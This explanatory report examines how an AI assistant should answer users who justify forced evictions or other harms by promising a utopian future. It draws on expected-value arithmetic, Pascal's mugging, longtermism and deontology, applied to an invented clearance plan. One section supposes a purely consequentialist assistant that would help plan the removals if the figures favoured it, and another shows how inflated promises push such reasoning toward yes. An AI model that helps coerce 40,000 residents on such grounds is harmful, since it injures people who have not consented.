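# How an AI assistant should respond to plans that trade present harms for utopian payoffs

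## What these plans share and what the assistant is asked to do

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, draft documents and increasingly carry out tasks for users. Some users ask for help with a plan that would injure, coerce or deceive people or take away their rights, and they defend it by saying it will lead to a far better world. In this report, the present harm is what the plan would do now to people who have not agreed to it. The utopian payoff is the future world, which the user describes as so good that almost any harm done to reach it looks small. Deciding how the assistant should respond involves the old moral question of whether anyone may make some people suffer for the good of others, and a new question about how to act when a system serves millions of strangers and cannot check most of what they tell it.

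In an invented case called the clearance plan, an adviser to a provincial government wants to build an automated city. The adviser says that in twenty years it will give 2 million people free housing and energy and end poverty. The site is home to 40,000 people. The adviser wants to remove them by force, without compensation or any right of appeal, because, the adviser says, negotiation would take years and the poor cannot wait. The adviser asks an AI assistant for help.

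The case is plausible. In the Indian state of Karnataka, the government has begun to acquire farmland at Bidadi for what it calls an AI-powered city. Kava and Karunakaran report in *Bidadi farmers resist AI city land acquisition after years under red zone* that the farmers had already lived for nearly two decades under restrictions imposed for an earlier township that was never built. They now fear for their livelihoods and dispute the terms of compensation and consent. The clearance plan is much harsher because it offers residents no such terms.

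Without its local detail, the adviser's case has seven parts:

1. a harm: forced removal, and the loss of home, work and neighbours that comes with it;
2. the people who bear the harm: the 40,000 residents;
3. a payoff: free housing and energy, and the end of poverty;
4. the people who receive the payoff: 2 million inhabitants of a city that does not exist yet, some of them not yet born;
5. the probability that the payoff arrives;
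6. the delay before it arrives: twenty years;
7. the claim that no milder route leads to the same place.

Other plans fill in these items differently. One user might want to rig a single election so that a wise government can abolish war, another to test a drug on prisoners without telling them because it might end ageing. The fifth item, the chance that the plan works, is often missing. The adviser has supplied the other six, but says that the city will work without estimating how likely that is.

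### The break-even chance

The usual tool for comparing a certain cost with an uncertain gain is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. Let H be the size of the harm, B the size of the payoff if it comes, and p the probability that it comes. Assume for the moment that the harm is certain, that the payoff comes whole or not at all, and that the only alternative is to leave things as they are. The expected value of the plan is then pB − H, and the plan pays only if

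p > H / B.

Suppose removal takes five life-years from each of the 40,000 residents, where a life-year is one year of good life for one person. The harm is 200,000 life-years. Suppose the city would give each of its 2 million inhabitants one extra life-year, for a payoff of 2 million life-years. The harm is 10% of the payoff, so the plan needs more than a 10% chance of success.

These figures are assumptions, and anyone who disagrees with them can substitute others. Life-years are also a poor measure of the harm police do to a family by dragging it out of its house. People who believe in constraints, moral rules against certain kinds of act that hold even when breaking them would produce more good, will deny that any value of p could settle the matter. The formula is still useful because it makes the missing number explicit and shows how the other parts of the plan affect it.

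The delay is a risk even if nothing technical can go wrong, because a later government could abandon the project. If the chance of that is 11% every year and there is no other danger, the city has slightly less than a 10% chance of lasting its twenty years, which is too low by the plan's own standard.

The claim about milder routes matters just as much. If another route would reach the same payoff with probability q at a smaller harm h, the harsh plan must be compared with that route rather than with leaving the site untouched, and it comes out ahead only if p exceeds q + (H − h) / B. Suppose buying the residents out, at prices they accept, would harm nobody and give the project an 8% chance of success. Clearance would then need a chance of more than 18%. An adviser who asserts that there is no alternative is in effect setting q to zero without argument.

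The adviser might now claim that the city is the first step towards a civilisation that will last for millions of years, and that a trillion future people will each gain one life-year from it. The harm is still 200,000 life-years, but the payoff is now a trillion, so the break-even chance falls from 10% to 1 in 5 million.

Nothing about the site, the residents or the engineering has changed, but the result now depends almost entirely on the size of the promise. Suppose the harm were as bad as possible and the plan killed all 40,000 residents, each with forty years of good life ahead. Against the promise to 2 million people, the break-even chance would rise from 10% to 80%, and most people would want very good evidence before accepting that the plan was so likely to work. Against the promise to a trillion, it would rise from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 625,000, which a determined advocate could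 still claim for nearly anything. There is a limit to what 40,000 people can lose, but a user can make the promise as large as they like by typing a bigger number.

Evidence is also less useful when the probabilities are very small. People can use budgets, energy figures and the history of planned cities to argue about whether an automated city has a 5% or a 20% chance of success. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell a chance of 1 in 5 million from a chance of 1 in 50 million, yet the trillion-person plan breaks even at the first but not at the second.

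This manoeuvre closely resembles what philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens someone with an astronomical punishment unless they hand over something small. The victim thinks the threat is almost certainly empty, but calculates that refusing still carries a greater expected loss than complying. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits the idea to Yudkowsky in 2007 and Bostrom in 2009, and gives a version in which the victim is an AI whose only goal is to maximise paperclips. Someone tells the AI that they control an infinite universe and will eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it gives up a tiny amount of resources. The AI would comply even if the probability that the threat is credible were only one in a trillion. The adviser relies on the same arithmetic, with a promise in place of the threat, but asks for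 other people's homes rather than the listener's own resources.

Expected-value reasoning can require people to prefer a minuscule chance of an astronomical payoff to the certainty of a modest one. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), which proposes an alternative, lists this as a fault because the preference seems at best optional. But every alternative, including ignoring very small chances, has its own problems. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, shows that any theory of the value of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of enormous gain. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Under a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being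 better than C.

Expected value theory is reckless if it sets no upper limit on how much good can count. It then leads to what Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls fanaticism, the view that however good an outcome may be, a tiny chance of some vastly greater good beats it. An assistant that dismissed the adviser's trillion-person argument as a plain blunder would therefore be wrong about the state of the philosophy. But the paradox concerns how good a gamble is, and doesn't settle who may be made to risk what. Francis, in *Summary*, a plain-language account of the same paper, illustrates timidity with a person who stays at home and runs out of toilet paper for fear of the traffic, and recklessness with one who borrows £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because they have a lottery ticket. Both are gambling with their own lives and money, while the adviser is gambling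 with other people's.

### Taxes, quarantine and compulsory purchase

The adviser can fairly reply that governments impose burdens on unwilling people every day for a larger good, and hardly anyone thinks an assistant should balk at helping a tax office. If the clearance plan is objectionable, it must be for a reason that doesn't also apply to ordinary public sacrifices.

Taxes take money from people who would rather keep it. But taxpayers can vote on the rates, dispute a bill and get a refund, and much of the money goes to schools and hospitals that already exist. Quarantine is more coercive because it confines people who have done nothing wrong, but it ends after days or weeks, and the danger it averts is near and often measurable. Both practices are tolerable, even without the consent of everyone they burden, because the loss is limited or reversible, someone independent will hear complaints,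 and the benefit is likely.

Compulsory purchase, in which the state buys land from an owner who does not want to sell, is much closer to the clearance plan. In 2007 the United Nations rapporteur on adequate housing presented guidelines on development-based evictions that set out a detailed standard for it. Under the guidelines, an eviction must have a basis in law, comply with human rights law, serve solely to promote the general welfare, be reasonable and proportional, and come with full and fair compensation and rehabilitation. Authorities must first explore all alternatives and show that the eviction is unavoidable. Residents are entitled to a public hearing where they can challenge the decision or propose another plan, to court review, and to a lawyer, free if necessary. Replacement homes must be ready before anybody moves. If the state takes land, it must provide land of equal or better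 quality and cannot substitute cash.

The clearance plan might pass the public-purpose test, because housing the poor is a public purpose and the guidelines allow that land reform for the benefit of deprived people may justify an eviction. But the plan fails the tests on compensation and appeal, and the adviser has offered no evidence that removal is unavoidable. The guidelines also cover evictions carried out "under the pretext of serving the 'public good'", so a good purpose does not exempt a project from the other tests.

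Consent and reversibility only partly distinguish acceptable relocations from unacceptable ones. The guidelines guarantee residents full and prior informed consent to relocation, but they also allow the authorities to go ahead after at least 90 days' notice if a fair hearing finds a continuing need to relocate people. They also acknowledge that development projects seldom allow anyone to return. Even a lawful compulsory purchase may therefore be permanent and override a refusal. This makes compensation and appeal more important, because they are the protections that remain when a person can neither refuse nor return.

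In March 2026, the rapporteur Balakrishnan Rajagopal presented a newer, non-binding set of principles that takes a similar position. According to *Guiding Principles on Resettlement* (2026), an account from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, the principles treat involuntary resettlement as a last resort, challenge "public interest" as a blanket justification, and place all the costs on those who are responsible for the move or gain from it.

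Compensating the residents would also strengthen the plan by the adviser's own calculation. If payments and decent new homes cut each resident's loss from five life-years to one, the chance of success needed to break even falls from 10% to 2%, ignoring the financial cost. That cost should not be an obstacle. The plan has fifty beneficiaries for every person it displaces, and a city rich enough to house 2 million people for free could presumably house 40,000 more. If planners promise abundance but budget nothing for the people they injure, either the abundance is doubtful or somebody has decided that those people do not matter.

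### What the user wants from the assistant

The adviser has not yet said what the assistant should do about the plan, and "help with the clearance plan" could mean at least six things.

The adviser may want an explanation of how expected value works, what usually happens to people after a forced move, or why some philosophers think such trades can be right. Students and opponents of the plan ask the same questions. The adviser may instead want the best possible argument for clearance, perhaps for a debate, perhaps to find out whether it is convincing. Or the adviser may ask for an assessment of whether the plan is any good, which is the only one of the six requests to which "no" is an ordinary answer.

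Persuading others involves people outside the conversation. The adviser might want a speech for the provincial assembly, or a leaflet telling residents that the move is temporary when it is not. The speech could match the argument word for word, but the assembly, unlike the person who asked for a one-sided case, may not know that it is one-sided.

Operational help means what officials need to carry out the plan: a timetable for the removals, a map of the roads to close, and a list of the households most likely to resist. Finally, the adviser may want the assistant to act. If it has access to the province's systems, it could send the eviction notices, cut off the electricity accounts and book the lorries itself.

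When the assistant acts rather than explains, fewer human decisions stand between its output and what happens to the residents. Somebody still has to adopt, design and staff a plan and give the order after the assistant explains it, but a family loses electricity as soon as the assistant cuts off the power. Yet distance from the final act does not remove all responsibility. IHRB counts consultants, contractors and auditors as part of the chain of impact in a resettlement, and says responsibilities also apply where people make decisions using artificial intelligence tools.

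Requests for action matter more now that assistants can carry them out. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the October 2026 revision of the company's public rules for its models, gives as a reason for the change that the models "take more consequential actions in the world". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new rule that, unless explicitly instructed otherwise, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. The rule matters for the clearance plan because an adviser could easily present it as a planning exercise, and an assistant that believed this might send real notices to real addresses.

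These requests overlap. An assessment that recommends moving the residents in four stages already contains most of a timetable, and a user can put an argument written for a seminar into a cabinet paper the same afternoon. A user can also move from one kind of help to another. The adviser can first ask how economists value a life-year, then ask for the strongest case for the city, then for a version the assembly would accept, and finally for the list of households.

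## The view that a large enough future good can justify harm now

Whether an assistant should give any of this help depends partly on whether the adviser could be right. Consequentialists, who judge an act by its results alone, believe that harming some people can be right if it does enough good for others. They point out that if the automated city would really end poverty, leaving the 40,000 residents in peace means leaving 2 million people poor. Their poverty is just as bad for them even though nobody set out to harm them.

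### Trotsky's test and Dewey's reply

The Russian revolutionary Leon Trotsky defended a view of this kind in *Their Morals and Ours*, an essay published in the Marxist monthly *The New International* in 1938. Stalin's courts were then condemning old Bolsheviks on invented charges, and critics argued that Trotsky was no better than Stalin because both believed that the end justifies the means. Trotsky didn't disown the maxim, but he replied that it settles little on its own because the end also needs to be justified.

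For Trotsky, an end is good if it gives humanity more power over nature and abolishes the power of people over one another. A means is permissible if it "really leads to the liberation of mankind". He therefore rejected means that set workers against each other, that replace people's faith in themselves with worship of leaders, or that "attempt to make the masses happy without their participation". He thought there was no greater crime than deceiving the masses or staging false trials, because such methods could only prolong the rule of a clique. The clearance plan fails this test because the adviser proposes to end poverty by decree, without involving the residents except to make them leave.

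Trotsky's limits protected only one side, however. In 1919, during the Russian Civil War, he introduced a decree that made hostages of the relatives of disloyal army commanders. Nearly twenty years later he took full responsibility for it. He wrote that it had led to hardly any executions, and that a less generous revolution would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives. The essay contains no evidence for that number. Trotsky made a more serious argument to supporters of the Spanish republic in its war against Franco. They knew that modern war kills old people and children but still thought it better than fascist rule, so, he argued, they too believed that some ends justify terrible means.

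On this view, results alone determine whether an act is justified, so a change in circumstances can reverse the judgment. Trotsky opposed assassination by lone terrorists because he believed no individual could replace a mass movement, but he thought blowing up Franco and his staff in the middle of the Spanish Civil War would be entirely expedient.

The American philosopher John Dewey, who had led the commission that cleared Trotsky of Stalin's charges, was not a hostile critic. Dewey (1938) replied to Trotsky in *On Their Morals and Ours*, also known as *Means and Ends*. He agreed that only consequences can justify a means, but disagreed about how to find out what the consequences will be.

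Dewey distinguished between an end as the actual result of an act and an "end-in-view", the idea of a result that guides people while they act. He thought the maxim that the end justifies the means has a bad name because people justify their acts by the end-in-view. Their sincerity about the goal seems to excuse them from checking what their methods will do. Someone who believed that ends and means depend on each other would examine every likely means without deciding beforehand which one was necessary.

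Trotsky had deduced the means, class struggle, from what he called the law of all laws of social development. Dewey compared this to a physician who deduces the only possible route to health from a law of biology and then sees no need to examine anything further. Even if the law were true, we would know only what is going to happen, and somebody would still have to show that the result would be liberation. There are also many ways to conduct a class struggle, and we would have to compare their effects to know which to choose. Dewey did not rule out class struggle, but he wanted to see the evidence for it.

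A Marxist could answer that the law summarizes evidence from many past struggles, and that engineers routinely make deductions from the laws of mechanics. This is partly fair, but engineers also test their bridges. Trotsky never answered the argument himself. Novack (1965), a Trotskyist who took it up a generation later, writes that Trotsky wanted to but had too much other work.

The adviser makes the mistake that Dewey described, by settling on forced removal before examining any other means.

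### Astronomical numbers

More recent defenders of the view rely on the size of the future instead of a law of history. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of other stars. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10 trillion stars, and supposed that each could support 10 billion people, or 10²³ people at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses that many potential lives, or tens of trillions per second, which Bostrom rounded up to 100 trillion. Assuming that minds could run on computers powered by the stars, he put the loss at 10²⁹ lives per second.

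Bostrom argued against haste, even though 40,000 evictions look like nothing next to such numbers. He concluded that utilitarians, the consequentialists who try to maximise total well-being, should care far more about whether the great future arrives than about when. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small share of the lives they could support, while extinction wastes all of them. Reducing the risk of a permanent loss by one percentage point would be worth a delay of at least 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years.

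This weakens the trillion-person version of the clearance plan, because the adviser's only argument for force is that negotiation is slow. Suppose the promised civilisation would last a million years and negotiation would delay it by five. The delay would reduce its value by 5 parts in a million. If forced removal reduced the chance of success by even a slightly larger proportion, perhaps by provoking sabotage or turning voters against the project, it would be the worse choice by the adviser's own reasoning.

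The adviser could reply that many people who are poor today will die before a slower plan can help them. Speed does matter more if we count only people who already exist, as Bostrom accepted. But that excludes the trillion future people, which makes the payoff small enough for ordinary evidence about costs and engineering to matter again.

### From the best outcome to a duty

Bostrom's calculation concerns which future would be best, and most people deny that anyone must always do what is best. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, try to close this gap. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. To show that this creates duties, they give what they call a stakes-sensitivity argument:

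1. If a great deal of value is at stake, no serious constraint stands in the way, and the freedom to put one's own interests first is a comparatively minor matter, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions that people face today meet all of these conditions.
3. So in those decisions, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

Earlier, the paper argues that, in the same decisions, the options closest to the best overall are also close to the best for the far future. If both arguments work, people have a duty to act for the far future.

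The support for premise 1 comes mainly from examples. Kant held that one should not lie even to save a friend's life, and a common objection is that this ignores how much is at stake. In wartime, people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives, although they could refuse in peacetime. For premise 2, Greaves and MacAskill consider a philanthropist choosing between malaria nets and AI safety research, and a graduate choosing between careers in development economics and AI safety. The philanthropist violates nobody's rights by giving money to one charity rather than another.

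Driving people out of their homes does, so premise 1 does not apply to the clearance plan. Greaves and MacAskill also discuss atrocities directly, though only in a footnote. They think strong longtermism would not justify the guillotine even if the French Revolution had good long-term consequences. They find it much more plausible that a constraint is absolute, or nearly so, when it forbids such a serious wrong. They add that in almost all cases there is another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. In the formal part of the paper, one of their results applies only after they have removed every option that would do net harm in the short term.

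The adviser therefore needs a stronger principle, on which enough future good can override even a serious constraint. Many philosophers accept such a principle. Threshold deontology, for example, holds that constraints apply until the stakes pass a certain level. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a defence of Greaves and MacAskill on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls their premise "extremely modest" because moderate deontologists already accept a stronger one. That makes the premise easier to accept, but it also shows that the adviser can look to moderate deontology for support. If the threshold is a finite number of life-years, a user can pass it by promising more life-years.

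Karri Heikkinen argues that even the modest principle conflicts with the view that small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh a large loss to one. In the clearance plan, each resident loses five life-years and each future inhabitant gains one. Anyone who compares one resident with one future inhabitant at a time will side with the resident, whether the city has 2 million inhabitants or a trillion.

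Greaves and MacAskill reply that this way of thinking would excuse people from acting in some cases where they ought to act. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other particular person, and so can a voter. But they concede that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people. The residents of the site are identified people, so the reply is weakest in the case the adviser faces. Heikkinen thinks that longtermists would do better to argue openly against such views than to try to accommodate them.

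Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, objects that a decision that affects the far future also changes who will be born. People who would not otherwise have existed cannot complain that a different choice would have left them better off, so it is unclear why the value of their lives should override what we owe to people alive now. Greaves and MacAskill reply that climate policy also changes who will be born, and most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet alive, but governments clearly ought to act. That reply seems right to me about cutting emissions, because nobody has a right to emit without limit.

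 It offers less support for evicting people who have done no harm.

### Singer's warning

The philosopher Peter Singer has doubts about this reasoning, even though he is a utilitarian himself. In *The hinge of history*, Singer (2021) discusses the idea that humanity is in the few centuries that will decide whether intelligent life survives and spreads through the galaxy. He warns, crediting the philosopher Phil Torres, that this perspective can make every problem short of extinction seem almost insignificant and can be used to justify doing almost anything to improve the odds. Lenin and Stalin found a justification for their crimes in Marx's vision of communism, as the Nazis did in the promise of a "Thousand-Year Reich".

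Singer does not accuse today's longtermists of wanting atrocities, but he says Marx never imagined that a regime governing in his name would terrorise its people. People who act on a theory may leave out the careful conditions its writer attached. Singer advises choosing means that also serve people who are alive now or soon will be. Helping people out of poverty and into education may be as good a way as any to influence a decisive century, and it will still have been worth doing if the century proves otherwise.

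Many longtermists can accept this advice. A 2022 article from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, quotes it in their defence and argues that for many people the best way to improve the distant future may be to make today's world more just and better able to handle crises. Some leading longtermists also reject the claims that make drastic action seem urgent. MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that we are not. Greaves and Tarsney say in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view and leave open whether a more far-reaching one is true.

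These answers work well against the charge that longtermists secretly favour terror, but less well against the worry about users. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence, and would not have known to support science. They use the example to discuss how to decide when one is unaware of important considerations, and conclude that the problem does not defeat expected value theory. The theory may survive, but the victims of the violence would still have suffered because of a mistake.

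### The double-or-nothing bet

The modern arguments all rely on expected value, so they are open to the charge of fanaticism, because tiny chances of vast payoffs can dominate every choice. A 2022 interview shows how a series of individually attractive bets can also leave someone relying on a tiny chance of a vast payoff.

In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried headed the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a prominent donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and whether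 he would keep playing it, double or nothing.

Bankman-Fried first wanted to be sure that the new Earth would be a real addition, and asked how anyone could know that the offer was genuine. Setting those doubts aside, he accepted the game. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2% (0.51 × 2 = 1.02) but cuts the chance of having anything left by almost half.

| Rounds played | Earths if every round succeeds | Chance that anything survives | Expected number of Earths |
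|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 35 | 34 billion | 1 in 17 billion | 2.00 |

After ten rounds, the expected value is up 22%, but the chance that anyone is still alive is about 1 in 840. The odds never change, so a player who was right to accept the first round has the same reason to accept the next, and anyone who keeps accepting forever is certain to lose everything. When Cowen suggested this, Bankman-Fried replied that the game might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

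FTX collapsed that November. Tsipursky (2022), writing in *Fortune*, linked the collapse to the reasoning behind the bet and called taking the bet even once morally atrocious. The interview is poor evidence of why FTX failed, because Bankman-Fried was answering a hypothetical question. But he saw what strict risk neutrality implies and accepted it, so the interview is better evidence of that implication.

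A player can justify refusing the bet by valuing each extra Earth less than the one before. If two Earths are worth only 1.41 times as much as one, the bet is worth 0.51 × 1.41, or about 0.72 of an Earth, so the player should keep the Earth they have. But this is hard to reconcile with the idea that a person's life matters just as much no matter how many other people there are.

### Is fanaticism a mistake?

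Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. It seems at least permissible to save the thousand. They call fanaticism, the problem this case illustrates, one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

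Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. Suppose someone starts with a sure benefit and can repeatedly exchange it for a payoff ten times as large, at odds that are 1% lower each time. Every exchange looks attractive, but after about 2,750 of them, the chance of getting anything has fallen below one in a trillion. Anyone who wants to avoid that result must at some point refuse a tenfold gain because of a 1% reduction in the odds.

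Other ways of avoiding fanaticism have problems too. Someone who ignores every chance below a cutoff must treat a chance just under it as worthless and one just above it as possibly decisive. For someone who puts a ceiling on how much good can count, whether to take a gamble today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, because past good affects how close the world is to the ceiling. Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism must often rank two gambles in an order they know they would reverse if they learned more.

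Some of these points also count against fanaticism. Russell examined the argument from remote events and the argument from what one would think after learning more, and found that the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism. One can also accept the oddity of consulting an Egyptologist before placing a bet, since letting a thousand people die for a one-in-a-trillion chance would be strange too.

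Greaves and MacAskill reply, more practically, that longtermists may not need to rely on such tiny chances. They suggest that $1 billion of careful spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe from AI. That is higher than the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 500-mile drive, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt against that risk. At the same rate, a single donor's $10,000 would have a 1 in 10 billion chance. The defence is therefore stronger for governments than for individuals, and it depends on an estimate that Greaves and MacAskill list among the weaker parts of their case.

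Infinite payoffs are even harder to handle. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that the math works well when the numbers are finite, but that he knew of nobody who had thought about infinity and been happy with the result. If the adviser promised infinite happiness, any chance above zero of achieving it would justify the clearance, as well as every rival plan offered with the same promise.

### What such an assistant would do with the clearance plan

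An assistant that held this view could not refuse just because the plan hurts people. It would explain the theory, make the best case for the city if someone wanted it for a debate, and take the adviser's request for an assessment seriously. It would begin by asking for the missing probability.

Suppose the adviser produced good evidence that the city had a 20% chance of success. With a payoff of 2 million life-years and a harm of 200,000, clearance would have an expected value of 400,000 − 200,000 = 200,000 life-years. That is better than leaving the site alone, but the assistant would also have to consider a milder plan, in which the province paid the residents, rehoused them and heard their appeals. Suppose this cut each resident's loss from five life-years to one, but delayed the city by five of the fifty years in which it would do good. The payoff would fall by a tenth, to 1.8 million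 life-years. At the same 20% chance, the milder plan would be worth 360,000 − 40,000 = 320,000 life-years.

So the assistant would decline to draw up the removals and offer to help with the milder plan. It could do this without believing that anyone has a right to stay in their home. It would have similar reasons to refuse to write the leaflet telling residents that the move is temporary. Residents who know the truth can point out errors in the plan, and the province will find it harder to build anything later if people learn that it lies to them. The assistant might also think a general rule against such help does more good than judging each request separately.

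If the adviser again counted the trillion future people, a change of only 1 in 5 million in the chance of success would matter as much as the residents' entire loss. Anything that raised clearance's chance of success by more than that would justify it, and anything that lowered the chance by the same amount would condemn it. Nobody can measure such a difference or even tell whether the chance would rise or fall. Greaves and MacAskill accept that in everyday decisions, effects this unpredictable plausibly cancel out, so the decision depends on the foreseeable ones. An assistant that applied the same reasoning here would base its answer on the losses of the 40,000 residents, which it can foresee.

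The refusal depends on the figures, though. If hearings and compensation would cut the chance of success from 20% to less than about 13%, perhaps because investors would leave, clearance would be better than the milder plan on this view. An assistant that held only this view would then have to help with the timetable for the removals, provided that the evidence was good, there was no better alternative, and clearance did no wider damage.

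## The view that some harms are ruled out whatever is promised

An assistant that judged only by results would help plan the removals if hearings and compensation would drive away enough investors. Investors' reactions are an odd reason to force 40,000 people from their homes. Many philosophers think the residents have a claim to be left alone that does not depend on what investors do, and that the adviser must answer it before adding up any benefits. They call theories with such constraints deontological, from the Greek word for duty.

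### Using people and clearing them away

Immanuel Kant stated the best-known constraint in 1785, that people must always treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, as an end and never merely as a means. Passengers use a bus driver as a means of getting to work, but not merely as a means, because the driver has agreed to the job and can leave it. A doctor who secretly tests a drug on prisoners gives them no such choice.

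The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007, revised 2024) describes a modern version of this view called the means principle, which says that people have a right not to be used without their consent as a means to good consequences. The principle explains why people judge two familiar cases differently. Nearly everyone condemns a surgeon who kills a healthy patient and uses the organs to save five others. But if a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, most people think a bystander may switch it to a side track where it will kill one. The surgeon can save the five only by using the patient's body, whereas switching the trolley would save the workers even if the side track were empty.

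The clearance plan does better on this test than one might expect, because the builders do not need the residents' bodies or labour and would prefer that nobody had ever lived on the site. The residents are in the way, like the worker on the side track. A narrow means principle therefore condemns the drug trial, and probably the leaflet that tricks residents into leaving quietly, more clearly than it condemns the evictions.

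Wider principles do cover the evictions. In Voorhoeve's *Frances Kamm* (2009), an interview with the Harvard philosopher, Kamm suggests roughly that it is permissible for a greater good itself to cause a lesser harm, but not for the harm to be a step towards the good. When the trolley turns, the five are safe, and their safety puts the one at risk. In the clearance plan, the harm comes first, and the good is supposed to follow twenty years later.

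Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) protects the residents more directly, because it gives people rights over their property as well as their bodies. Nozick treated these rights as side constraints, which limit how anyone may pursue a goal. A government whose goal was to reduce evictions might evict one village to save three others, but a side constraint against eviction would forbid this. Kamm (2024) describes the difference as one of priority. People may pursue the greater good only in ways that respect a side constraint, so the constraint is not simply weighed against the greater good.

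Nozick's argument starts from the fact that people lead separate lives. Someone may sensibly put up with a painful visit to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers and benefits. Utilitarians extend this reasoning to society, but Nozick objected that society is not a larger person who loses in one part and gains in another. If the province evicts the residents, they lose and other people gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* replies that a utilitarian need not believe in a social super-person, and can simply hold that less suffering is better, whoever would have suffered. Nozick has to show that a gain can make up for a loss only within one life, and then that this gives each person a right against interference. The article finds his case for the second step suggestive but not compelling.

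He also wavered about compensation. In one chapter he lets people cross some of each other's boundaries without consent if they pay in full for the damage, which resembles compulsory purchase. Elsewhere he says that an owner has the right to decide what happens to the property. That would forbid every forced sale, including one for a hospital or a railway, which is more than most defenders of the residents want. Both positions rule out the clearance plan, since it pays no compensation.

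Some versions of deontology give weight to the fact that the assistant itself would not drag anyone out of a house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on deontology describes a view on which the strictest duties cover what people do themselves, but not what they enable others to do. On this view, someone whose family will otherwise die may drive terrorists to the place where they will kill a policeman, but may not kill him. By the same logic, an assistant could draft the timetable for the removals if the benefits were large enough, but could not cut off the residents' electricity. Officials could then use the assistant for every task except those that directly harm the residents. Theories based on victims' rights handle this better, because the residents' rights give everyone, including planners and their helpers, a reason to respect those rights.

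### One violation to prevent five

Suppose someone has sent a trolley towards five people in order to murder them, and a bystander can stop it only by pushing an innocent stranger into its path. Defenders of constraints say that the bystander must not push. Critics object that if it matters so much that nobody violates the right not to be killed, it seems irrational to allow five violations rather than commit one. They call this the paradox of deontology.

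One answer is that the bystander becomes a killer only by pushing. This can look self-absorbed, since it tells people to avoid personal guilt while the world gets worse. It also cannot explain a case of Kamm's, in which someone plants a bomb that will kill five people, repents, and can stop it only by killing a sixth. All the deaths would be the bomber's doing, so a bomber who wanted to be responsible for fewer killings should kill the sixth person, but Kamm thinks that even the bomber must not do so.

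Kamm's own answer, as she explained it to Voorhoeve, is based on the victims' status. If the bystander may kill one person to prevent five murders, then everyone, including the five, is the kind of being whom others may use in this way. The five still die if the bystander may not kill, but they and everyone else then have a higher status, which Kamm calls inviolability, because nobody may use them in this way even for a good purpose.

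This is probably the best reply available. It shows that a constraint can express what people owe one another without being a way to minimise violations. It does not settle whether that status is worth five lives. Shelly Kagan objected that people also have status because of what others must do to save them, and that making everyone more inviolable makes everyone less "saveable". Kamm answered that we should test saveability one person at a time. The owner of a valuable jug might sacrifice it to save a great many knick-knacks without thinking that any one of them was worth much. Voorhoeve pointed out that the number of knick-knacks needed is still some evidence of the value of each. Kamm also admitted that she did not know what makes human beings inviolable.

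Richard Yetter Chappell's *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) shifts the question from what the bystander should do to which outcome one should prefer. A defender of constraints who hopes for fewer murders has to hope that the bystander acts wrongly, while one who hopes that the bystander does nothing seems to care too little about the five. Hoping for the wrong act is less uncomfortable than it sounds, since people are often glad of a result that nobody had the right to bring about.

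This paradox is little help to the adviser, because the clearance plan violates the residents' rights in order to benefit others, not to prevent a larger number of forced removals. Someone could think it right to kill one person to prevent five murders and still refuse to evict one family to give fifty people free energy.

Another objection applies more closely to the plan. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a 2026 summary of a paper by Kacper Kowalczyk, describes three people shut in suitcases, one on a bridge and two on the track below. Nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would stop the train and raise each person's chance of survival from one in three to two in three, so all three have reason to want it, yet the constraint seems to forbid it. The adviser could make a similar argument, since someone with an equal chance of being any of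 the 40,000 residents or the 2 million inhabitants would gain about five weeks of life, on average, from a plan with a 20% chance of success.

Unlike people in suitcases, the residents know who they are, and the adviser wants to remove them because they would say no. A bargain they might have agreed to in ignorance gives them nothing now, whereas compensation would.

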